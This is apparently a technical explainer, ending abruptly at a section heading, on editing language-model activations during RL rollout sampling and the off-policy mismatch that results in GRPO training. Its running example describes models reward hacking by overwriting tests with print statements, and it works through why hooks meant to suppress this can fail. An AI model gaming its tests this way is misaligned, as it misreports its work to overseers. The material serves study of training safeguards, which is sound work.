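# Activation interventions during RL rollout generation and the resulting off-policy mismatch

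## How a language model is trained on its own samples, and how its activations are edited

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model writes text, a program or a second model scores it, and an optimiser changes the language model's weights to make text like the high-scoring text more likely. Developers apply RL after the initial training on large text collections, and use it most for mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the answer. The model learns from its own samples rather than from worked solutions, so anything that changes how it generates text also changes what it learns.

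Researchers can change what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). They have begun to make such edits while the model generates its training data, and to turn them off before updating the weights. The data then come from a slightly different model than the one that learns from them.

### One training step

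In RL, a policy assigns probabilities to actions. A language model's actions are tokens, so the model itself is the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training.

Most of the work below uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less memory and compute. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

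Take a single mathematics problem. The policy writes a group of eight responses, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each rollout then gets an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

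The correct responses get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a response has the same advantage, so a correct algebra step in a failed response is penalized along with the error that made it fail. If all eight responses fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to learning.

In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a large advantage, regardless of what the success consisted of. With one success in eight responses instead of two, the successful response gets +2.65. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a bias towards problems where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and notes that one variant of GRPO drops the division for that reason.

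The optimiser next turns advantages into a change of weights. For each token it forms a probability ratio:

ρ = (probability of the token under the policy being updated) / (probability of the token under the policy that sampled it)

Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the tokens before. GRPO maximises the average, over all tokens and rollouts, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

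where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits and ε is a small number. The clipping comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), whose concern was that maximising ρA alone would produce excessively large updates. Its effect is narrower than the formula suggests. As Lambert works through case by case, the gradient vanishes in only two situations. With ε at 0.2, a token with positive advantage gets no further push once it has become more than 1.2 times as likely as when the model sampled it, and a token with negative advantage gets none once its ratio has dropped below 0.8. Everywhere else the ordinary update goes ahead. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model.

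The ratio ρ matters more when each batch of samples is used for several updates. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update after each round of sampling, so the sampling policy and the updated policy were still the same when the gradient was computed, and ρ was 1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sampled 16 responses per question, generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches, so the weights had already changed fifteen times by the last mini-batch. The ratio can account for this drift only if its denominator is the probability under the policy that generated the responses.

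### Two programs with the same weights

A language model generates a response one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Training on that response is a different computation that generates no new tokens. The trainer passes the finished response through the model all at once, reads off the probability of each token, and works backwards to find how each weight affected those probabilities.

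Engineers therefore tend to use different software for the two jobs. In the usual arrangement, described by Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts, and a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. In many systems the two engines also run on different processors, and the trainer periodically sends updated weights to the inference engine. Lambert's practical reason is that reasoning models can produce responses of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, which makes generation the bottleneck, and a system that strictly alternates between generation and training leaves expensive hardware idle while it waits for the longest response.

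Because the inference engine and the trainer are separate, it is easy to edit activations in one and not the other. The edit is made by a hook, a piece of code that intercepts the activations at some layer during a forward pass, alters them and passes them on. A hook doesn't change the weights, so removing it restores the original model exactly. If a researcher installs the hook only in the inference engine, the trainer receives the finished text but not the altered activations, and it recomputes everything from the text without the edit. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (Zeng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup. The rollout engine applies the edit at the prompt and at every generated token, and the edit plays no part in backpropagation, which computes the gradient.

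Even without a hook, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token from identical weights. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in numerical precision and in the order in which the engines add numbers. *Avalon-M1* (2026) instead used a single engine and a single copy of the weights for both jobs, which removed part of the discrepancy, though some remained because the two phases still ran different low-level code. Developers would like to shrink these unintended discrepancies, but a hook adds a deliberate one that has to be big enough to change what the model writes.

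### The residual stream and its directions

Most of the hooks in this literature act on the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

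*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that the output of any component can influence any later component, because everything in the stream is a sum. An edit at one layer therefore affects all later layers. It also affects later tokens, because the model uses its activations at earlier positions to predict the next token. Since each layer adds to the stream, a later layer can restore what a hook removed, so eliminating a component of the activations may require hooks at several layers.

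To edit a concept one needs to know where it lies in this space. The working assumption is that many concepts correspond, roughly, to a direction. The standard way to find one is to collect pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, record the activation for each text at a chosen layer, and average the differences:

v = average of (h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ is the activation for the text that has the property, and h₋ is the activation for its partner. The texts don't need to be strictly paired. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average activation over harmless prompts from the average over prompts that a model should refuse.

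Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that this average is the best single shift in one specific sense. Write D for the difference h₊ − h₋ and ask which fixed vector v, added to every h₋, lands closest to the matching h₊ in mean squared distance. The error splits into two parts:

E‖D − v‖² = E‖D − E[D]‖² + ‖E[D] − v‖²

The first part does not involve v, and the second is zero exactly when v is the mean difference. This result concerns distances between activations and does not guarantee any effect on behaviour, so Im and Li also tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. For refusal, the target answer had an average probability of 87.5% when steering with the mean difference, 79.2% with a vector taken from a trained classifier, and 64.5% with the direction along which the differences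 varied most. The mean difference came first for all seven behaviours, though the rest of the order varied.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) extracted a direction for taking illegitimate shortcuts, which matters for the later experiments. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that didn't involve programming. In one pair, the first sentence is about closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the second is about fixing the underlying problem. They computed the direction by averaging over 60 pairs, using the activation at the last token of each sentence in layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the model. The direction sorted all 20 held-out pairs correctly, but this was an easy test because those pairs were written to the same recipe as the rest. In a harder test on the model's own programming rollouts, scores along the shortcut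 direction separated cheating from non-cheating rollouts with an AUC of 97 (50 would be chance), while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored 51 to 57. Wu and Tang also extracted the direction again after RL training and found it almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. If it had changed, a hook built before training might no longer have targeted the same concept.

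### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering adds the direction to the activation h, scaled by a strength α:

h → h + αv

A negative α pushes in the opposite direction. Values of α from different papers are hard to compare because the size of the push also depends on the length of v. Zeng and colleagues scale their vectors to length one and use α = 0.5, so the push always has length 0.5. One method in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) also uses 0.5, but multiplies it by a raw mean difference, so the push is half as long as that difference.

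Directional ablation removes the direction instead. With v scaled to length one, the dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v, and the edit subtracts exactly that much:

h → h − (h·v)v

The result, h − (h·v)v, has no component along v. Its dot product with v is h·v − (h·v)(v·v), which is zero because v·v = 1. The part of h perpendicular to v is unchanged.

There is also a one-sided form, which Wu and Tang use. It removes the component only where it is positive:

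h → h − max(h·v, 0)v

A two-dimensional example shows how the three edits differ. Let v = (1, 0) be the concept direction. Steering with α = 2 moves the activation (3, 4) to (5, 4), and it would add the same 2v to any other activation, whether or not the concept was present. Full ablation and one-sided ablation both move (3, 4) to (0, 4). They differ on (−3, 4), which points away from the concept. Full ablation moves it towards the concept, to (0, 4), while one-sided ablation leaves it unchanged. One-sided ablation is the natural choice for suppressing shortcuts, since full ablation would also erase whatever in the activation marks a response as the opposite of a shortcut.

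### Where the hook is on

The clean policy is the model with the hook off, and the hooked policy is the same weights with the hook on. A training step has a sampling phase and an updating phase, and the hook can be on or off in each, so there are four possible placements.

| Hook on during | Source of the data and policy trained |
|---|---|
| Neither phase | The clean policy writes the data, and the update trains the clean policy. |
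| Sampling only | The hooked policy writes the data, and the update trains the clean policy. |
| Updating only | The clean policy writes the data, and the update trains the hooked policy. |
| Both phases | The hooked policy writes the data, and the update trains the hooked policy. |

The same weights change in every row. What differs is the computation through which the gradient passes on its way to them.

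Training is on-policy when the hook is off during both sampling and the gradient update, or on during both, because the same policy then generates the data and learns from them. If the hook is on in only one phase, training is off-policy. The GRPO formula doesn't show this mismatch. *VSPO* (2026), for example, samples with steering but computes both the numerator and denominator of the ratio ρ from the clean policy, so ρ doesn't account for the hook. Zeng and colleagues apply a separate, capped correction factor.

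The clearest example of editing activations only during the update comes from outside RL. Chen and colleagues trained models on fixed reference answers, which neither the clean nor the hooked policy had written, and added a vector at the answer tokens. They removed the vector for testing, reasoning that any remaining gain must be in the weights.

Researchers use the hook only during sampling for two purposes, both of which arise because GRPO learns only from behaviour that appears in a rollout.

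One reason to steer during rollouts is to find rare good behaviour. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight samples will almost always all fail, and the model will learn nothing from them. Steering may push some of the eight onto a different line of reasoning. If one of those succeeds, it gets a large advantage, and the update can make that solution more likely in the clean policy, which then has to produce it without steering.

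The other is to keep bad behaviour out of the data, especially reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. Wu and Tang built a simple example in which models wrote programs and earned 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models also had permission to overwrite the tests, though no prompt suggested it, and they learned to replace the checks with print statements that could not fail. A hack and an honest solution both score 3.5, so GRPO gives them the same advantage within a group. On hard problems honest solutions are scarce, so the hack may be the only success in its group. One hack among sixteen rollouts, the group size in these experiments, gets an advantage of about +3.9 if the other fifteen merely compile. Ablating the shortcut direction during sampling should make such rollouts rarer, but a hack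 that never appears can be neither reinforced nor penalized, because GRPO computes advantages only for sampled rollouts.

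## The gradient when only the sampling is altered

When the hook is on during sampling and off during the update, the hooked policy, μ, generates the training text, but the gradient changes the probabilities of the clean policy, π. How much of the hook's effect ends up in the weights depends on which baseline the trainer subtracts from the reward and which probabilities it puts in the denominator of the ratio. A toy example with two outcomes and one trainable number shows this. All figures for it below are derived mathematically, not measured in an experiment.

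### The on-policy starting point

In the toy example a response is either a hack, which pays 1, or an honest attempt, which pays 0.2. A single logit θ sets the clean policy's probability of hacking:

π(hack) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the clean policy hacks with probability 0.5. The hook cuts that to 0.05.

On-policy training follows the gradient of the expected reward J,

∇J = E_π[ R ∇log π ]

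where R is the reward and ∇log π is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of the sampled response fastest. With one logit, ∇log π equals 1 − π(hack) for a hack and −π(hack) for an honest attempt, so +0.5 and −0.5 here. The on-policy gradient is

0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.20

A positive number means that θ rises and hacking becomes more common.

On-policy, subtracting a constant baseline b from every reward leaves this average unchanged. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the standard short proof. The baseline contributes −b E_π[∇log π], and

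E_π[∇log π] = Σ π (∇π / π) = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. The baseline therefore affects only the noise in the estimate. The proof needs the π that weights the average to cancel the π in the denominator, and that fails once the samples come from another policy.

### Sampling from the hooked policy

Now let μ supply the samples and leave everything else alone. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so with large groups and no division by the standard deviation the expected update is

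E_μ[ (R − E_μ[R]) ∇log π ] = Cov_μ(R, ∇log π)

This gradient is the covariance, over hooked samples, between the reward and the clean policy's ∇log π. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) derived a more general formula for the mismatch between inference and training engines, which allows any function of the importance weight. Replacing every weight with 1 gives the uncorrected case. They also proved that a finite group estimates the covariance without bias up to a constant factor, which is 15/16 for a group of sixteen and can be absorbed into the learning rate.

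The mean reward of the hooked samples is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. Hacks therefore score 0.76 above the baseline and honest attempts 0.04 below it:

0.05 × 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.95 × (−0.04) × (−0.5) = 0.019 + 0.019 = 0.038

The hook reduces the gradient towards hacking to about a fifth of its on-policy size but doesn't reverse it. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the honest attempts, because an occasional hack raises the group's mean reward above 0.2, which gives every honest attempt in that group a small penalty.

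The two values of ∇log π always differ by exactly 1 in this example, which reduces the covariance to

0.8 × μ(hack) × μ(honest)

where 0.8 is the difference in pay. The product stays positive as long as both outcomes occur. The hook can shrink the update but can't reverse it.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly offsets the hook's shrinking of the update. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4 under the clean policy and 0.174 under the hooked one, so the normalised updates are 0.50 and 0.22. The hook therefore shrinks the update by a factor of 2.3, compared with 5.3 without the division. The difference in reward between the hack and honest work cancels because it appears in both the covariance and the standard deviation, so a hack that earned only slightly more reward than honest work would get the same normalised update.

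Those figures assume very large groups. With 16 rollouts per group, 44% of hooked groups (0.95¹⁶) contain no hack. All rewards in these groups equal 0.2, so they contribute nothing to the update. Averaged over all possible groups of 16, the normalised update is about 0.16 with the hook and 0.48 without it.

### The baseline becomes part of the objective

Under the hooked policy, the average of ∇log π in the toy example is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × (−0.5) = −0.45. The general expression comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

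KL(μ‖π) = Σ μ log μ − Σ μ log π

The trainer treats the samples as fixed, so only the second term depends on the weights being updated. Differentiating it gives

E_μ[∇log π] = −∇KL(μ‖π)

With a baseline b, the expected update is therefore

E_μ[ (R − b) ∇log π ] = E_μ[ R ∇log π ] + b ∇KL(μ‖π)

Raising the baseline moves the clean policy away from the hooked one. Lowering it makes the clean policy imitate the hooked one, because minimising KL(μ‖π) is the same as supervised training on μ's samples. In the toy example the update is −0.07 + 0.45b:

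| Baseline | Hook off while sampling | Hook on while sampling, no correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| 0.156 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.24 (mean reward of hooked samples) | 0.20 | 0.038 |
| 0.6 (mean reward of clean samples) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Changing the baseline is harmless on-policy, but here it determines whether the model learns to hack. The exact match in the last row occurs only because the probability starts at 0.5, but the risk is general. A PPO value network trained to predict reward from unhooked rollouts would supply a baseline near 0.6, which would remove the suppression.

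*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also notes that a baseline changes the expected update when sampling is off-policy. Adding a constant to the reward has the same effect. If the reward were 2 for a hack and 1.2 for an honest attempt, the difference would still be 0.8 and the on-policy gradient still 0.20, but the update without a baseline would go from −0.07 to −0.52. Such shifts don't change the covariance, which is partly why Han and Hu recommend estimating it.

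Some training methods deliberately lower the baseline. Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) sets it a constant δ below the group mean. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, showed that this adds exactly δ times the gradient of supervised training on the sampler's output, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise describes AsymRE as adding a penalty that enforces imitation of the sampled responses. Both papers address data from older or different policies rather than activation hooks, and in that setting imitation keeps the model close to behaviour that the data cover. When the sampler carries a hook, imitation also teaches the clean policy to behave as though the hook were on. In the toy example, setting the baseline more than 0.084 below the group mean makes the update reduce hacking.

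Without a baseline, the direction of the update depends on whether the hook suppresses hacks by a larger factor than the reward favors them. A hack earns 5 times the reward of an honest attempt, and the hook cuts the odds of a hack by a factor of 19, from 1 to 1/19. Because 19 is larger than 5, imitation of the hooked samples outweighs the extra reward for hacking, and hacking declines. If the hook cut the odds only fourfold, hacking would grow. Imitation also copies whatever else the hook does to the text, including any loss of quality, and reinforces failed honest attempts along with successful ones.

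### Two candidates for the denominator

So far, every sample has had equal weight in the update. GRPO's ratio ρ is supposed to correct for a mismatched sampler, and a trainer can get the probability in the ratio's denominator in two ways.

Before changing any weights, the trainer can run the model over the finished text with the hook off and store the token probabilities as the denominator of ρ. At the first update, the numerator comes from the same clean policy, so ρ is 1 for every token, however strong the hook was. In later mini-batches, ρ moves away from 1 only as the weights change.

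An identity in *PR2* (2026), written for inference and training engines that disagree, shows what this leaves out. With the hook in place of the engine difference, it reads

(clean now) / (hooked sampler) = (clean at sampling time / hooked sampler) × (clean now / clean at sampling time)

Recomputing with the hook off keeps the second factor but sets the first to 1. The update stays at 0.038 in the toy example, and the logged values of ρ would make the run look perfectly on-policy. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation of the open-source training library that Zeng and colleagues used, lists omitting the first factor as a common implementation mistake. *RTPO* (2026) describes a similar fault without activation edits. An agent generates its actions from a shortened conversation history, but the trainer recomputes their probabilities from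 the full history, which biases the gradient estimate.

Leaving the hook out of the ratio is a mistake when the goal is to estimate the on-policy gradient, but *VSPO* does it on purpose so that the update transfers steered behaviour into the unsteered model. It calls the steered rollouts on-policy because the current weights produce them. Yet it labels as off-policy a comparison method that adds an instruction to the prompt during sampling and removes it for the update, even though the gradient has the same form in both cases. Its better argument is that steering creates a smaller mismatch, since the original model assigned much higher likelihood to the steered text than to prompted or rewritten text. *VSPO* also warns that too large a contrast between steered distributions may cause significant off-policy problems.

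*VSPO* steers in both directions, with coefficients such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, and its theoretical analysis assumes that the positively and negatively steered distributions average out to the clean policy. If they did, the pooled samples would be on-policy. The assumption holds in the toy example only because the clean hacking rate is 0.5. The original hook lowers the rate to 0.05, an equal push upward on the logit would raise it to 0.95, and the two average to 0.5. With a clean rate of 10%, the same pushes would produce rates of about 0.6% and 68%, which average 34%. Symmetric steering therefore oversamples a rare behaviour, which is useful for exploration but makes the pooled samples off-policy.

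The trainer can instead use the sampler's probabilities, which the inference engine can return along with the text. The ratio then starts at 0.5/0.05 = 10 for a hack and 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 for an honest attempt, before any weight has changed. With ε at 0.2, GRPO's clipping zeroes the gradient for the hack, because its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1.2, and for the honest attempt, because its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 0.8. The model therefore learns nothing from this problem.

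Clipping treats the gap between the hooked and clean policies as the result of earlier updates, and it blocks updates that would widen the gap while allowing those that would narrow it. A hack that scored below its group's mean would therefore pass the clip, and its penalty would be ten times the usual size. Most tokens in a long response have ratios close to 1, so clipping drops only some of them. The dropped tokens are those that the hook made rarer in responses that scored well, and those that it made more common in responses that scored badly. Putting the sampler's probabilities inside the clipped ratio thus preserves some of the suppression as a side effect.

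A third arrangement keeps both factors and clips only one. Zeng and colleagues calculate ρ from clean probabilities, apply the clip to that, and multiply the result by a separate weight, the clean probability of the token divided by its steered probability. Li's name for this scheme is decoupled PPO. The weight stays outside the clip, so a large value doesn't stop the token from contributing. Zeng and colleagues cap it, for reasons that belong with the engineering of corrections. Without a cap, the first update in the toy example compares as follows, with a mean baseline and no division by the standard deviation:

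| Denominator | Factor on a hack | Factor on an honest attempt | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed with the hook off | 1 | 1 | 0.038 |
| Sampler's own, inside the clipped ratio | 10, clipped | 0.53, clipped | 0 |
| Both, with the sampler's outside the clip | 10 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

### A full correction cancels the suppression

The last row restores the on-policy gradient exactly:

0.05 × 10 × 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.53 × (−0.04) × (−0.5) = 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.20

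Hacks are ten times rarer than they would be under the clean policy, and each one counts ten times as much. The general identity is

E_μ[ (π/μ) R ∇log π ] = E_π[ R ∇log π ]

and the hook doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The baseline becomes neutral again as well, because the weighted average of ∇log π is zero.

If a hook is used to suppress reward hacking during rollouts, an exact correction for the mismatch removes the hook's effect on the expected update. Any suppression that reaches the weights therefore comes from the part of the mismatch that the trainer leaves uncorrected. Without any correction, though, the trainer follows a gradient that isn't the gradient of expected reward for the policy with or without the hook.

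In GRPO the correction overshoots, because the standard deviation still comes from the hooked samples. Dividing the restored 0.20 by 0.174 gives 1.15, more than twice the normalised on-policy update of 0.50. Averaged over groups of sixteen, the corrected update is about 0.82 and the on-policy update about 0.48. A developer who ablated a hacking direction, weighted the samples exactly and kept GRPO's normalisation would push the model more strongly towards hacking than if they had used no hook.

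Steering for exploration doesn't create the same conflict. Suppose the clean policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and steering raises that to one in ten. A group of eight then contains a success 57% of the time, compared with 0.8% without steering. The correction gives each success a weight of 0.01, so the expected gradient is again the on-policy one, but it comes from frequent small updates instead of rare large ones, which can make the estimate less noisy. To make the expected gradient larger than the on-policy one, the trainer has to leave some of the mismatch uncorrected here too.

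The cancellation has two exceptions. One is that importance weighting can't recover an outcome that the altered sampler can never produce. Han and Hu state that the sampler must give positive probability to every response that the trained policy could produce. If the hook reduced hacking to exactly zero, every rollout would be honest, every reward would be 0.2, and with a mean baseline the update would be zero whatever the weights. A hook alone can't do this, because the softmax that turns logits into probabilities never outputs an exact zero, but a sampler that discards unlikely tokens can. Zeng and colleagues turned such filters off during training, which kept every token possible.

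The other exception is that training uses finitely many samples. In groups of sixteen, 44% contain no hack to upweight, and in the rest the correction overcompensates. Before normalisation, a group with one hack gives an update of 0.25 and a group with two gives 0.46, while the average over all groups is correct apart from the factor of 15/16. As *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) points out, samples with both a high weight and a large gradient dominate the variance, and here those are the hacks. By effective sample size, a common measure, sixteen hooked rollouts are equivalent to about three unhooked ones.

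If the hook is strong enough, this noise has nearly the same effect as the first exception. Wu and Tang's training runs had 200 steps of 256 rollouts each, or 51,200 in total. If a hook reduced the probability of a hack to one in a million, about 95% of runs of that length would never sample one. In those runs, exact weights would leave the suppression intact, even though the expected gradient still points towards hacking, because that expectation would come entirely from a rare event with a weight of several hundred thousand.

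### The same destination without importance weights

Training also often includes a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, and one way of applying this penalty cancels the hook's effect on its own. Cao and colleagues studied when the best policy is a stationary point of an off-policy update, meaning that training that reaches it stays there. They proved that without a KL penalty, this requires weights proportional to the importance weight of the whole response, at least for every response whose reward differs from the baseline. With a KL penalty, the best policy can also be stationary without any weights if the trainer includes the penalty in the reward and subtracts the group mean of the combined quantity.

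The toy example shows why. Let the reference be the starting policy, at θ = 0, and let β be the strength of the penalty. The combined reward is R − β log(π/π_ref), and the difference between a hack and an honest attempt falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − βθ. The uncorrected update is then

μ(hack) × μ(honest) × (0.8 − βθ)

The gradient reaches zero at θ = 0.8/β. The hook changes the two probabilities that multiply it, which affects how fast training moves but not where it stops. With β = 0.2, training stops at θ = 4, where the hacking rate is 98%, whether the hooked policy started at 5% or 50%.

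The effect of the KL penalty depends on how it enters the objective. Cao and colleagues note that the original GRPO objective differs from theirs in this respect, as well as in its ratio and normalisation. When the hook makes hacks rare, the reward term shrinks but a penalty applied separately from the reward doesn't shrink with it, so the penalty can hold the policy at a lower hacking rate. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for finite data also requires the sampler to cover every policy the model might become, and a strong hook makes that harder.

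### Hacking can grow without a change in representation

The toy calculation so far covers a single update. To follow training further, suppose that the hook subtracts a fixed amount from the logit. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 takes a subtraction of 2.94, so

μ(hack) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − 2.94)))

The uncorrected update with a mean baseline is still 0.8 × μ(hack) × μ(honest), which is positive for every θ, so the logit keeps rising and hacking becomes more common under both policies. When the hooked policy reaches a 50% hacking rate, θ is 2.94 and the clean policy hacks 95% of the time. The hacking rate in the training samples is therefore far lower than the model's rate once the hook is off.

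The hook delays the rise in hacking less than the first update suggests. With small steps, hooked training takes about three times as long as ordinary training to bring the clean policy to a hacking rate of 75%, but exactly the same time to bring it to 95%. Ordinary training slows down as hacks become more common, because groups in which every rollout hacks have no reward differences to learn from. Hooked training starts slowly and speeds up, because its groups become more evenly mixed as the clean policy hacks more. Once the clean policy hacks more than about 81% of the time, hooked training increases hacking faster than ordinary training does. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the early figures but not the tie at 95%.

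The hook subtracts the same 2.94 throughout and works as well as it did at the start. The model's tendency to hack has grown enough to outweigh this fixed subtraction, but the model hasn't moved the concept to another direction or found a path around the edit. Wu and Tang attribute the hacking that remained after their ablation runs to parameters that are "free to route around the blocked direction". They may be right, but a high hacking rate isn't evidence of rerouting, since the rate can climb without it. The loss they write down contains no importance weight, so the uncorrected covariance applies.

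### Steering just before the output layer

A real hook acts on activations, and in general its effect on token probabilities has no simple formula, because the edit passes through further layers first. The exception is an edit to the final activation, h, immediately before the output layer. That layer multiplies h by a matrix W with one row per token in the vocabulary and adds a bias c to produce the logits z = Wh + c. The softmax function then turns z into probabilities. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, studied steering at this point as a way to adapt a model without training it. Let v be the added vector, with its strength included. The logits become z + Wv, and from the definition of softmax the log-ratio of steered to clean probability for a token y is

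log( μ(y) / π(y) ) = (Wv)_y − [ A(z + Wv) − A(z) ]

where A(z) is the logarithm of the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. The first term is the push that the hook gives to token y. The bracket is a normalising constant, the same for every token at that position. The importance weight is e raised to minus this log-ratio.

The toy example fits the formula. The hook shifts the hack's logit by −2.94 and leaves the honest one at 0, and the normalising constant is log(20/19) − log 2 = −0.64. Subtracting it gives log-ratios of −2.94 + 0.64 = −2.30 for a hack and 0.64 for an honest attempt, which correspond to the weights of 10 and 0.53.

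With this kind of hook, the trainer can calculate Wv once and get every weight from the clean logits it already produces, without the sampler's probabilities. With a hook at an earlier layer, the trainer has to store those probabilities or run a second forward pass with the hook on. The formula also shows that the mismatch depends on how much Wv varies across the tokens that had appreciable probability, so the size of v is a poor guide to it. For example, a vector that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect, because the normalising constant absorbs it.

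Entesari and colleagues make this precise with the exact divergence at one token,

KL(μ‖π) = A(z) − A(z + Wv) + Σ μ(y) (Wv)_y

and with an approximation for weak steering, half the variance of (Wv)_y under the clean policy. The exact value in the toy example is 0.49. The approximation gives 1.08, so a hook strong enough to cut a 50% behaviour to 5% is already well outside the range where it can be trusted.

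Since Wv doesn't depend on the context, steering at this layer adds the same vector to the logits at every position. Training can overcome this constant shift the same way it does in the toy example. Directional ablation at this layer instead changes the logits by −(h·v)Wv, where v has unit length. This change grows with the component being removed, so training can't overcome it by increasing that component.

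The clean gradient does not distinguish the path the hook blocked from the others. The logit for a hack can be written as s + t, where s comes from the component along v, which the ablation deletes, and t comes from everything else. With the hook off during the update, log π has the same derivative with respect to s and t, so if each has its own trainable parameter, every reinforced hack raises them equally. The increase in t shows up in the next hooked rollouts and can look like a deliberate attempt to get around the ablation. The increase in s has no effect on rollouts while the hook is on, but it adds to the hacking rate when the developer removes the hook.

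## Importance-sampling corrections and their limits

Engineers developed the standard corrections for a mismatched sampler because the inference engine and the trainer can unintentionally assign different probabilities to the same token. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this gap while training Qwen2.5-32B, using vLLM for inference and FSDP for training. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave a probability of 0. In a lecture, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026), the same team reported a largest gap of about 0.4 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Patching vLLM to compute its output layer more precisely reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it.

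Their remedy was truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by

w = min( trainer's probability / engine's probability, C )

where C is a fixed cap. It improved training in the 32B runs. In a 1.5B run, where the two programs disagreed less, it neither helped reliably nor hurt. On grade-school mathematics with the 0.5B model, Yao and colleagues compared it with several variants, and only the capped weights worked consistently. Uncapped weights amplified the gradient noise, while putting the engine's probability inside PPO's ratio triggered the clip before any weight had changed.

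Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) then deliberately widened the gap by sampling with quantized model weights (rounded to 8 bits) to speed up generation, which took about 70% of training time. Performance dropped unless they applied the correction, which brought it level with 16-bit sampling. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) ran a similar test in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, training a 0.6B model for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. With an 8-bit sampler, test accuracy was 26.4% without correction and 43.2% with importance weights capped at 2, compared with 46.5% for a 16-bit sampler.

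*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect of the mismatch with an engine whose probabilities equal the trainer's bit for bit. In runs on a 30B model, reward with ordinary vLLM fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the matched engine reached 0.753. In separate runs on a 1.7B model, capping the token weights and discarding responses with a large accumulated mismatch produced results close to the matched engine's. These corrections therefore work well on small numerical errors, which are much easier to correct than the mismatch caused by an activation hook.

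### The three policies in verl

The training library verl keeps three policies apart, and Li documents the role of each. With a hook installed in the inference engine, they are:

| Policy in verl | What it is with a hook | Where its probabilities go |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Hooked policy at the time of sampling | Denominator of the importance weight |
| Proximal | Clean policy at the time of sampling | Numerator of the importance weight, denominator of ρ |
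| Current | Clean policy as the optimiser changes it | Numerator of ρ |

The hook and the engine's numerical errors make the rollout policy differ from the proximal policy. PPO's clip limits only the difference between the proximal and current policies, which comes from the optimiser's updates. Separating the two differences requires an extra forward pass to compute the proximal probabilities.

A faster setting, bypass mode, skips that pass and uses the rollout policy as the proximal policy. If a hook edits activations during rollout, the clipped ratio then includes the edit's whole effect, which is what reduced the toy example's update to zero. Bypass mode can also use explicit importance weights instead of PPO's clip. In either mode, the trainer has to treat a separate importance weight as a constant when it differentiates. Otherwise the gradient includes a spurious term that pushes the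 policy to change the weight itself.

### What a cap restores

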